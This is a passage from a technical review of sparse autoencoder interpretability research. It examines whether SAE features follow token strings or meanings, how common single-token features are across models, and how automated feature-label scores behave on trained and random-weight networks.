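Minegishi and colleagues applied the test to three public SAEs. The specificity they report can be used to calculate the share of different-sense pairs that have the same top feature.

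| SAE for | Same sense, same top feature | Different senses, same top feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In all three SAEs, the top feature was usually the same whichever sense the word had. The GPT-2 SAE did respond to sense, with a gap of 32 percentage points between the two columns. For the other two, the gap was only four points, which could be chance with 556 pairs of each kind. Someone who labeled those top features from sentences about astronauts would usually find them active on sentences about teeth too.

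A change of top feature doesn't prove that the SAE has found the meanings, either. Minegishi and colleagues looked at which output tokens each top feature makes more likely. For "space" in the astronaut sentence these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for the gap between teeth they included "occupied" and "vacated", which looks like a difference in sense. But for "ball" meaning a dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", followed by others such as "antine" and "park". The researchers connect "park" with social gatherings, but these tokens all complete a longer string (balloons, ballistics, balloon, Ballantine, ballpark). The feature for the ball in a game made "handler" and "player" more likely. The pair counts as a success because the top features differ, even though the feature for the dance seems to follow the letters.

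### Layers, components and types of SAE

Minegishi and colleagues also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. Specificity improved from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers, which fits the idea that the model works out a word's sense gradually. Within the fourth layer, an SAE trained on the output of attention had much higher specificity than one trained on the neurons' output or on the full state. This is plausible, since attention brings in the context. But the attention SAE also had a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so part of its high specificity may come from a top feature that changes even when the sense does not.

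Accuracy generally rose with dictionary size. For the fourth layer, it rose from 60% with eight features per number in the state to 67% with 64, then fell slightly at 128. For the sixth layer, it was still rising at 128.

The comparison of SAE types is harder to interpret. Researchers had introduced TopK and JumpReLU to get more accurate reconstruction from fewer active features. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. On the ambiguous words, however, ordinary ReLU had the best F1 scores, 0.76 in the fourth layer and 0.75 in the sixth. In the fourth layer, the best JumpReLU version scored 0.67 and the best TopK version 0.66.

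F1 is a poor measure of how well an SAE separates senses, because an SAE that ignores sense altogether scores 0.67. The JumpReLU version ignored sense almost completely. Its recall was 0.995 and its precision 0.5, which means that its top feature changed in only about 0.5% of different-sense pairs. The TopK version with 384 active features had a slightly lower F1, but its precision and recall imply that its top feature changed in about 73% of those pairs. The same calculation gives only 34% in the sixth layer. Ordinary ReLU still has a higher F1 than a purely string-driven SAE, but the F1 ranking of the other two is weak evidence of which separates senses better.

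These SAEs also had unusually many features active at a time, with 531 of 24,576 (about 2%) in the ReLU version and more in the JumpReLU versions. Their training data was unusual too, because by default the researchers used sentences from the same collection as the test. SAEs that are sparser and trained on general text may behave differently.

### Why better reconstruction may not separate senses

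The training loss offers a likely explanation. Suppose the state at "space" is t + s, where t is the part that both senses share and s is a part at right angles to it that belongs to one sense. Suppose the SAE already has a feature for t. If it adds a feature of length 1 in the direction of s, with activation a, the part of the loss that depends on s is

(‖s‖ − a)² + λa

This is smallest at a = ‖s‖ − λ/2, so the feature is worth using only if ‖s‖ is greater than λ/2. When the difference between senses is small, an SAE can reconstruct the state well without representing that difference. Minegishi and colleagues found that GPT-2's states for the same word in different senses point in similar directions, so s is probably small compared with t in many cases.

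The calculation also reveals a weakness in the test. Even if the SAE learns a feature for s, the feature for t will usually have the higher activation. An SAE that represents "the word 'space'" with one feature and "astronomy" with a weaker one has separated the word from its sense, but the test counts it as a failure because the top feature is the same in both sentences. The figures for the public SAEs therefore show that the strongest feature is often the same whichever sense the word has, but not that this is true of all the features. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using only the maximum and suggest comparing the whole set of active features.

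### A feature for "pit" on "python"

Another approach is to build the relation between general and specific features into the SAE. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each top-level feature its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature is active. A top-level feature for airports, for example, has lower-level features for US airports and for airport size. This design reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's states better than a standard SAE did. But one of the paper's example hierarchies has a strange parent, a top-level feature for "pit" that is active on "python" and has a lower-level feature that responds to "py" and "Python".

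The example appears in a comparison of the full design with ablated versions, which leave out one or both of two training penalties. It probably comes from the full design, because the paper's main text cites the same feature, number 547, as a case where the lower-level feature is relevant. A missing penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the example. Feature 547 has an activation of only about 0.1, but the other top-level features listed with it, including ones for "script", for "snap" and for "UK" and "London", are weaker still.

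The most obvious link between "pit" and "python" is spelling or sound, but meaning could also link them, since pit vipers are snakes and people speak of snake pits. Both versions without the sparsity penalty support the spelling or sound explanation, since each has a feature for "pi" that is active on "python", and one of those features has "Pyramid" among its lower-level words. The five words listed for the "pit" feature are all forms of "pit", so they can't settle which link it reflects. Testing "pith", "pitch" and "viper" as well would be a first step.

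The example doesn't show how the model interprets "python" in a sentence, because Muchane and colleagues trained this small SAE on the model's output vocabulary, which has one fixed list of values for each token. The input is therefore the same for the snake and the programming language. They also chose the examples to show a variety of features. In another version of the SAE from the same comparison, the strongest features on "python" were for "py" and for Java, so the "pit" feature may depend on the details of training.

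Their SAEs for real text provide better evidence about context. In a sentence about Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs, the hierarchical SAE used a top-level feature for words that sound like "pay", a lower-level one for the token "Pey", and a separate feature for comic books. The standard SAE used features for words ending in "ey", words beginning with "Pe", and parts of artists' names, but none of its 32 active features was for comic books. The hierarchical SAE therefore has separate features for the sound, the token and the subject, and a label for one would be wrong for the others.

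The same hierarchical SAE also has a top-level feature for marriage that is active on "nuptials" and "betrothed", on "svadba" in the title of a Serbian television show, and on the Hindi word "Shaadi". These words have no obvious spelling in common, so the feature is a good candidate for one that follows meaning.

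## How many features follow particular tokens

Examples such as the "pay" and marriage features don't show how common each kind is. To measure how common token features are, researchers have mostly counted the features that respond to a single token. Their counts for one layer of one public SAE range from one feature to 76% of the features, mainly because they used different tests.

### Showing GPT-2 one token at a time

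In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. These groups overlap because a feature for a single token, such as "the", also helps to reconstruct the state after pairs that end in that token, such as "of the".

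For a more direct test, they ran each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. A feature that activates on such an input needs no context. In layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one of these single tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm then checked whether these results predicted which tokens activate a feature in longer text. Within the 76%, the lone token with the strongest effect was correct for 39% of features, and at least one of the activating tokens was correct for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole layer. The 66% is the weaker result because a feature that dozens of lone tokens activate has dozens of chances to match.

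No single token activated the other 24%. A minority of the layer's features did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm describe these features as more semantically interesting and suggest that they depend on information from further back in the text.

They also described the first 21 features of this SAE by hand. Nine followed one word or fragment, such as "Pier", "told" or "Ste", and four followed a few tokens each. Most of the rest involved pairs of tokens or attention to earlier text, and they labeled one "Really not sure".

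### Why common tokens get features

Features follow particular tokens partly because a token's state in the middle of a text still resembles its state when the model processes it alone. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the final states of about 38,000 prompts with the lone-token states for the whole vocabulary. More than 20% of the time, the nearest lone-token state was that of the prompt's own last token, or of the same token with different capitals or spacing. This held at every layer they tested, even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens usually reproduced most of the state but reproduced the model's predictions much less well, so the earlier context affects predictions more than its size in the state suggests.

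Uneven frequencies in the training data add to the effect. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, about 2,000 short sequences occur more than a million times as often as a typical one. SAE training minimizes the average loss, so frequent states influence it most. The RES-JB SAEs reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones and with fewer active features.

The training loss shows how frequency leads to features. Suppose a token adds a component s to the state, and no existing feature reconstructs it. By the same calculation as for the senses of "space", a new feature for s lowers the loss by (‖s‖ − λ/2)² each time the token occurs, if it is worth using at all. If the token makes up a fraction p of the training text, the average gain is

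gain = p(‖s‖ − λ/2)²

A token that occurs once in 1,000 positions can therefore justify a feature at least as well as a theme that occurs once in 10,000, unless ‖s‖ − λ/2 is more than about three times as large for the theme as for the token.

Common tokens dominate training only because their states are both frequent and similar across contexts. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their own SAEs on sequences of 256 tokens, so only one state in 256 comes from a token preceded only by the opening marker. The states of common tokens stay similar at the other 255 positions, where more text comes before them.

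A wider dictionary has room for patterns that bring smaller gains, including rarer tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm compared layer-8 SAEs of increasing size and found that features in the smallest SAEs responded to broad sets of tokens. In medium-sized SAEs, several tokens typically shared a feature, and in the largest, features tended to respond to specific tokens.

The trend is different for another measure, the share of features that point in roughly the same direction as some token's vector. In the discussion under the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs*, the researchers report a share of about 25% in an SAE with 49,152 features and up to 66% in smaller ones. The larger SAE also had more dead features, which never become active, and these reduce the percentage. A feature can point towards a token's vector without responding to that token alone, so the two measures need not agree.

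### A lookup table for tokens

If much of a state is predictable from its token, an SAE doesn't need features for that part. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table T with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same, and the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = Df + c + T(t)

where t is the current token. Before training, T(t) is the model's state for that token alone, scaled by about a half. The table then supplies what is typical of the token, and the features have to account mainly for what the context has changed.

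On GPT-2 Small, this tokenized SAE matched the accuracy of an ordinary one with about 25% fewer active features, and it reached the ordinary SAE's final error six to ten times faster. The researchers also tested it on Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, by replacing the model's state with each SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the prediction loss rose. The table reduced this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16, and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The relative improvement shrank in later layers, though these SAEs had little training.

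A commenter on the forum objected that the table adds 50,257 vectors to the dictionary, so the improvement might come from size alone. The researchers replied that a tokenized SAE with 6,144 features beat an ordinary one with 49,152. With the table included, the tokenized SAE has 56,401 vectors, which is fairly close to 49,152, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the ordinary SAE was still improving when its short training run ended.

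The table reduced the share of features that respond to single tokens to below 5% in every tokenized SAE from the GPT-2 comparison. To see what replaced them, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They scored each for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), and for consistency, from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

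| SAE for GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with token table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with token table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |

This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. With 20 features per SAE, three features that each score two points higher raise the average by 0.3. RES-JB has no table, yet its complexity score is much closer to the tokenized SAEs' scores than to the other ReLU SAE's score. Differences in training can apparently affect the score about as much as the table does.

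One feature chosen as an illustration is active on words such as "erosion", "injury", "fumes" and "illness", which share a theme but not a spelling. But 10% to 50% of the features in tokenized SAEs were dead in layers 5 to 10.

### The census of single-token features

The largest counts cover several models. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million features in five models. Features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants were concentrated in layer 0, were much rarer in larger models, and were about 46 times as common in Google's GemmaScope SAEs as in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.9 million features in six models and gives the same ratio, along with the details needed to check it.

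Cho and colleagues took the 20 strongest activating tokens for each feature and applied three conditions.

1. The strongest activation v₁ had to exceed the second strongest v₂ by a clear margin, with (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ at least 0.3.
2. One word, including its variants, had to fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
3. The token had to begin with a word boundary, which excludes fragments from the middle of a word.

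In GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed, 331 of them in layer 0. Cho and colleagues give this as 1.48%, but they divided the total for all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in one layer. Out of all 294,912 features, the share is 0.12%.

The count also depends heavily on the conditions. Without the third condition, it rises from 364 to 4,227. If the first two are also loosened to 0.2 and 50%, it reaches 7,171, or 29.2% on the researchers' scale. Stricter thresholds reduce it to 148, or 0.60%.

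None of the 24,576 features at layer 0 can respond to context, because the RES-JB SAEs read the state before that layer processes it, when it contains only the token and its position. Even so, only 331 met the conditions. A feature that responds equally strongly to "recipe" and "recipes" would fail the first condition, and one for a word fragment would fail the third.

At layer 8, the census and Dooms and Wilhelm's tests cover the same SAE.

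| Test at layer 8 of RES-JB | Features that pass |
|---|---|
| Some lone token activates the feature | 76% |
| At least one such token predicts its activity in text | about 50% |
| The strongest such token does | about 30% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm describe it as one word or fragment | 9 of 21 |
| It meets all three of Cho and colleagues' conditions | 1 of 24,576 |

### Layer, model size and type of SAE

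Some of the concentration in layer 0 is real. Cho and colleagues compared feature directions in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small and found that 86.8% of layer 0's features had no close match in layer 1, while only 16.0% of layer 1's features had no close match in layer 2. This difference would be expected if attention begins to mix in context between layers 0 and 1. Some neurons also actively remove token information. *Neurons in Large Language Models* describes neurons that detect a token and then change the hidden state, and in over 80% of cases the change points away from that token's direction.

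But later layers may have more token features if researchers look at what features do to the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) classified features from the weights alone, without running any text. They checked whether the ten tokens that each feature promotes most had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether the feature's effect was concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria, with higher rates in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. When they used the tokens that a feature reads instead of those it promotes, the trend reversed, and the share became negligible after the first third of the model.

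Liu and Deng set their cut-offs at the median of a chosen layer, so the overall percentages depend on that choice, although the trends across layers were stable when they varied it. They call the features that pass "semantic". One of these promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "exh" and "EXC", which share letters more than meaning, and a different researcher could easily count it as a string feature.

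The decline with model size is also uncertain. On Cho and colleagues' scale, the share falls from 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B, or from about 77 features per layer to 23. The SAEs for both models have 16,384 features per layer, but those for the larger model have to reconstruct a longer activation vector, so they may have fewer features available for single tokens.

Neurons show the opposite trend, with more of them following particular tokens in larger models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* counts a neuron as a token detector if it is active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens occurs, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its activity. By this rule, the 66-billion-parameter model in the OPT family has 5,351 token detectors. This is a count rather than a share of all neurons, and larger models have more neurons in total.

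The 46-fold difference between types of SAE seems to rest on very few features. For Gemma-2-9B, 0.14% of 16,384 features is 23. A single feature out of LlamaScope's 32,768 per layer would give exactly the reported ratio. Cho and colleagues explain that converting LlamaScope from TopK to JumpReLU after training changed the activation values that their test relies on.

They therefore used a second test, which compares each feature's direction with the model's input vectors for tokens. They found 3,759 single-token features among the 688,128 for Gemma-2-9B (0.55%) and 2,872 among the 1,048,576 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.27%), so the difference between the models shrinks from 46-fold to twofold.

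This test is limited too, because it accepts only features above the 99th percentile for their layer on one measure and so can never select more than about 1% of a layer. Cho and colleagues compared eight types of SAE of equal width on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The test selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of features in six types and about 0.4% in the other two. They take the similarity among the six as a sign that the type of SAE matters little there, but the 1% cap would produce such a result even if some types had many more token features than others.

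SAE type made a clearer difference when Cho and colleagues removed features from the running model. In 178 of 208 single-layer tests, removing single-token features lowered the model's score for the token significantly more than removing comparable features did. But with LlamaScope, the token's rank no more than doubled for 96% to 98% of the features, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. Other features in LlamaScope apparently carry much of the same information. A percentage measured on one SAE therefore can't be assumed to hold for language models in general, or even for another SAE trained on the same model.

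### A lone word still has a meaning

A feature that responds to a lone token may still be responding to its meaning. A person who reads only the word "mortgage" knows that it concerns a loan, and the model's state for that token can include the same information. A feature for lending would then respond to "mortgage" by itself and count towards the 76%. The marriage feature would also count if it responds to "nuptials" alone.

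Some of the features that Dooms and Wilhelm described by hand seem to follow meaning as well as particular tokens. One of the four collections is "weeks", "months" and "years", and another is "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Spelling explains neither collection well. They regard such features as simple reconstructions of tokens, and argue that less common tokens share a feature with others of similar meaning because this reduces reconstruction error. That may be how the features arose, but a feature that responds to three words with similar meanings still partly follows meaning.

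Even the census includes mixed cases, such as a "Parks" feature that responds to "parks", "parking" and "Recreation". "Parking" contains "park" but has a different meaning, while "Recreation" is related to parks only by meaning, or by the phrase "Parks and Recreation".

Meaning-driven features may also need token information to work. In an early version of their method, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions from the encoder's input. Their example is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which is normally active on each of the three words when the right words come before it. Without the token directions, features like this often failed to activate.

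Conversely, a feature can be inactive on every lone token and still follow a string. It may activate only on two particular tokens in a row, or only on "the" in mathematical prose. It may also depend on position, and a lone token is only ever tested in second position, just after the opening marker. Showing whether a feature distinguishes the senses of a word requires sentence pairs like those of Minegishi and colleagues, because a lone token has no context.

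The counts set an upper limit on one kind of string-driven feature. A feature that responds to a particular token in every context must also respond when that token is alone, so at most 76% of the features in layer 8 of RES-JB can follow single tokens in this strict sense. Such a feature should also respond to the same token in longer text, which lowers the limit to about 50%. The counts set no lower limit, because any of these features might follow a meaning that its token carries. The upper limit also doesn't cover features that follow sequences of several tokens. Counting the features that follow meanings and subtracting them from the total doesn't give the number of string-driven features either. In the blinded census of *Beyond Token Scale*, 17.2% of token-level features passed as high-level concepts, but those that failed included features with no clear pattern as well as string-driven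 ones.

Even an exact count of string-driven features would not give the number of misleading labels, because some labels name the string. For 64% of the single-token features in GPT-2 Small, the Neuronpedia label contained the token itself. Some of the other labels may be too broad. Cho and colleagues found features for "operatorname", a formatting command in mathematical documents, in two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One is labeled "the string operatorname" and the other "mathematical operators and functions".

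Sometimes a string and a meaning are hard to tell apart because they nearly always occur together. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and its strongest token is always "forever". A method that reads the feature's direction instead of its top-activating examples gives the label "forever". Since that word nearly always refers to something lasting, the feature would rarely activate where the broader label doesn't apply, even if it follows only the string. But it would then miss sentences that express the same meaning with "eternal" or "everlasting".

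## Label scores on untrained models, and labelling that seeks counterexamples

Most laboratories now check labels with detection and fuzzing, two tests that take little compute. Both can give a high score to a label that names a meaning, even when the feature follows a single token. In 2025, researchers found that labels for features in a network with random weights could score about as well as labels for features in a trained language model.

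### Detection and fuzzing

Both tests come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They take less compute than the simulation score that OpenAI used on GPT-2, because the scoring model doesn't have to predict an activation for every token.

In detection, as in the test in the 540-feature naming run, a scoring model uses only the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scoring model receives the label and passages with some tokens marked, and classifies each passage as correctly or incorrectly marked. In a typical set, half the passages have marks around tokens where the feature was active, and the rest have marks around tokens where it was silent.

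Researchers report either the accuracy of these decisions or AUROC, the chance that the scoring model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. When the two kinds of example are equally common, guessing gives 0.5 on both measures and perfect answers give 1. The labels in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* had median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Many described the strongest examples, which came from one or a few languages, and missed weaker activations in others. Drawing the labeller's examples from the whole range of activations reduces this problem, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that it raised scores significantly.

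A feature that is active only on "vegetables" is about the easiest case for either test. The labelling model gets the same word in every passage and uses it as the label. The scoring model then only has to check for that word, so neither model needs to interpret the rest of the passage.

Fuzzing may also penalize a wrong label less than detection does. For example, a feature that fires on " bank" might be labelled "financial institutions" but also fire on a passage about a river bank. In detection, the scoring model will probably answer no for that passage because it is about a river, and this counts against the label. In fuzzing, the model is given the river passage with "bank" marked and another passage with "the" marked. Since "bank" fits the label better than "the", the model may accept the river passage, and the label then gets credit for a passage it doesn't describe.

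### Scores for networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They compared five versions of each model in Pythia, an open family with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

- The trained model, unchanged.
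- A model with random weights throughout, including the initial values for each token. The random numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.
- A model with random weights in its layers but the trained initial values for each token.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control, which kept the trained weights but replaced a token's initial values with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred.

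They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 64 features for each dimension of the state and 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the labels.

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. That fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated trained from random weights in a one-layer model.

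Heap and colleagues also list individual scores for two randomly sampled features from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. The average scores across those 16 features for four of the versions are below.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean fuzzing score | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random layers, trained token values | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random layers and token values | 0.87 | 0.09 |
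| Control, with new token values at each occurrence | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Sixteen features are too few to rank the first three versions, but enough to set them apart from the control.

Some of the high-scoring labels name a meaning that the feature clearly doesn't follow. One feature from a network with random layers is active on "hand", and three of its five listed examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". Its label, which describes body parts and objects held in the hand, scored 0.917. The marks around "hand" were presumably enough for the scoring model to match the examples to that label.

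The trained model has labels like this too. One feature is active on "Kre" in names such as Kreikas, Kreber and Kreiger, but its label, which scored 0.961, describes words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition, return or renewal. Another label, "The color 'black'", scored 0.993, although three of its feature's five examples are about Black Americans and a fourth is about blackjack.

A few entries are harder to interpret. One label describes polite expressions of gratitude and scored 0.946, but its five examples show only "cou", in "couple" and in French words such as "Découvrir". The feature may also respond to a word of thanks that those examples omit, or the list may pair the label with the wrong examples.

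### Token entropy

The last column of the table shows a measure that did separate the trained model from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the top-activating examples, added up the activation on each distinct token, and computed how widely it was spread. If pₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

H is zero if all the activation falls on one token. If it is split evenly between k tokens, H is log k, so it grows as more tokens share the activation. (All the listed values are below 1, so they are probably scaled.)

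Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later features depend less on individual tokens, but stayed low at every depth in the random versions. Among the 16 trained features, the four from the first two layers sampled have a mean entropy of 0.10 and a mean label score of 0.94, while the four from the last two layers have means of 0.52 and 0.71. The features that look least like token features got the worst label scores. One of the late features is active in five passages about Procter & Gamble, but the labelling model called it a feature for short word fragments. Here the labelling model made the opposite mistake, naming a kind of string when the examples share a subject.

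Entropy does not measure meaning, though. The control has the highest entropy because its features respond to tokens with no consistent pattern. Heap and colleagues learned more by considering entropy and label score together. In the random networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained model had features with both responses to many tokens and high-scoring labels.

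Even this combination can't classify a single feature reliably. A feature active on " bank" only in passages about lending has zero entropy, and so does one active on every " bank". The feature for tokens beginning with "sta" follows spelling, but it would have high entropy, and an accurate label for it could score well.

### How token identity survives random layers

It may seem odd that a network with random weights has features that anyone can label. But the researchers draw the weights only once, and the network then applies the same ones to every token. The state at a position is a running sum

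h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₗ

where e holds the token's initial values and each u is what one layer adds. Nothing removes e on purpose, because the network has not learned to remove anything. The neurons in each layer also produce the same output whenever they get the same input, so part of what they add is specific to the token as well. Attention brings in earlier positions, but an untrained network has no learned preference for the useful ones. It probably adds something close to an average over many of them, which varies less between passages than the token itself does.

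The state at "vegetables" therefore keeps a recognisable component in layer 24, and an SAE can detect it. Random initial values make this easier because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so one token's direction is easy to tell from another's.

The control supports this explanation. It keeps all of the trained model's weights but gives a token such as "vegetables" different initial values each time it occurs, and label scores fall to chance. So a language model can label features from random layers if each token starts with the same values every time, and without that consistency it can't label features even from trained layers.

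Heap and colleagues suggest a more general version of the idea. If text already consists of a few active elements out of many possible ones, multiplying it by a random matrix W keeps that structure. An input x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, becomes Wx = (WD)z, which has the same z but new directions. Random networks might also create such structure. When they passed word vectors through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than it needed for the original vectors. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more in Pythia.

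An untrained network has tokens but has not learned what they mean, so one of its features can respond to unrelated words. In the version with random token values, one label includes both "audio" and "laid", and another lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". In trained GPT-2, by contrast, Dooms and Wilhelm found features shared by "weeks", "months" and "years". Words with related meanings have similar states only if training has made them similar, so which words share a feature is better evidence about meaning than the label score is.

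### Objections, and random parts inside the SAE

A high score on an untrained network can be accurate. If a feature responds to "vegetables" and is labelled accordingly, the label is correct whether or not the network has learned anything. The result counts against inferring from a high average score that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues limit their claim in this way and accept that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones. They point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks. They also tested only one family of models and used only one model to write the labels.

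Label scores also appear to depend on more than how token-like a feature is. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports lower scores in the earliest layers than in later ones for a large SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Early features depend most on the token itself, so they should have scored highest if the scores measured only token-likeness.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B under three kinds of restriction. One fixed the decoder's directions at random values, another let them move only slightly from random starting values, and the third fixed the encoder's weights at random values. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and tested each label on 100 passages, half of which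 activated the feature.

With the slightly movable decoder, labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests are not enough to certify that an SAE has found meaningful features.

For labels, however, this comparison is weaker than it looks. In this version the encoder was free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active and therefore which passages the labelling model sees. The decoder could also change to some extent. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting value.

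The SAE with the random encoder is the better test of labels. Its scores were much lower, but about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, even though they were only random directions with a learned threshold. Similarly, annotators found patterns in most sets of sentences chosen using a random direction in BERT. A feature can therefore get a respectable label score even if its direction has no special role in the model.

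The same study shows that an SAE can favour common patterns. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial states from 3,200 known features, some of them far more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent. Those three still reconstructed the states fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. The same bias favours common tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't rule out a dictionary full of token features.

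### Looking for passages that refute a label

Random passages that don't activate a feature rarely challenge its label, so Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for "close negative" sentences, which resemble the sentences that activate the feature but don't activate it themselves. These refute a label more effectively than random sentences. They also have the labelling model write structured descriptions, because earlier labels tended to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings.

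For the " bank" feature, a close negative could be a sentence about a credit union approving a loan. It resembles the finance passages but doesn't activate the feature, which is evidence against the label "financial institutions". Close negatives can expose misses like this one, but not false positives such as a sentence about a river bank, which activates the feature and so can't be a negative. To find false positives, someone has to search the active passages for ones that don't fit the label, or write such passages.

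The results also depend on how the search measures similarity. A measure based on subject matter would find the credit union, while one based on wording might find sentences about "banks" or "banking". Those sentences could show that the feature prefers one exact form, but they would be little help in telling whether it distinguishes lenders from rivers. In later work, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guide the search for counterexamples to the claim that certain features represent reasoning.

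### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

A labeller can also ignore the input and look at what a feature makes the model more likely to write. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of doing this. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its last state into a score for each possible next token:

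w = U · norm(v)

where norm is the scaling that the model applies before this last step. The labelling model, GPT-4o mini, sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest. In the other method, the researchers force the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts, and the labeller sees the tokens whose scores change most.

The researchers tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge had to pick the text that matched the label, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

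For features from Gemma-2's main state, labels based on activating passages passed the output test 49% of the time. Labels based on output tokens passed 57% of the time with the method that uses less compute and 55% with the other. Giving the labeller both kinds of evidence worked best, and on Gemma-2 it scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method on both tests.

The input test would probably not reveal that our " bank" feature follows the string rather than the meaning. A language model asked for five sentences about financial institutions is likely to use the word "bank" in at least one of them. One such sentence is enough to raise the average above that of five unrelated sentences, so the label can pass even if the feature misses the other four. The test also has no step that checks the feature on sentences using "bank" with a different meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge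 that a pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how a feature behaves.

The output tokens themselves can be more revealing. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, Minegishi and colleagues found the tokens "oons", "istics" and "oon", which point to spelling more directly than any passage about dancing would. But these tokens show what a feature promotes, which can differ from what activates it. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words to do with war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared input and output labels for 100 features, 41% of the pairs were similar, 13% had no clear relation, and in 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. The more general label is useful if the feature is general, but misleading if the feature follows one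 word.

The method also found new token features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output tokens to write prompts for a sample of Gemma-2 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and activated 62% of those on the main state and 9% of those on the neuron layers. For 73% of the features they revived, a prompt containing only the start marker and one token was enough. Sentences written by a language model to fit the label worked for only 12%. A feature that responds to a single token but to none of 150 sentences about its supposed subject is a strong candidate for a token feature.

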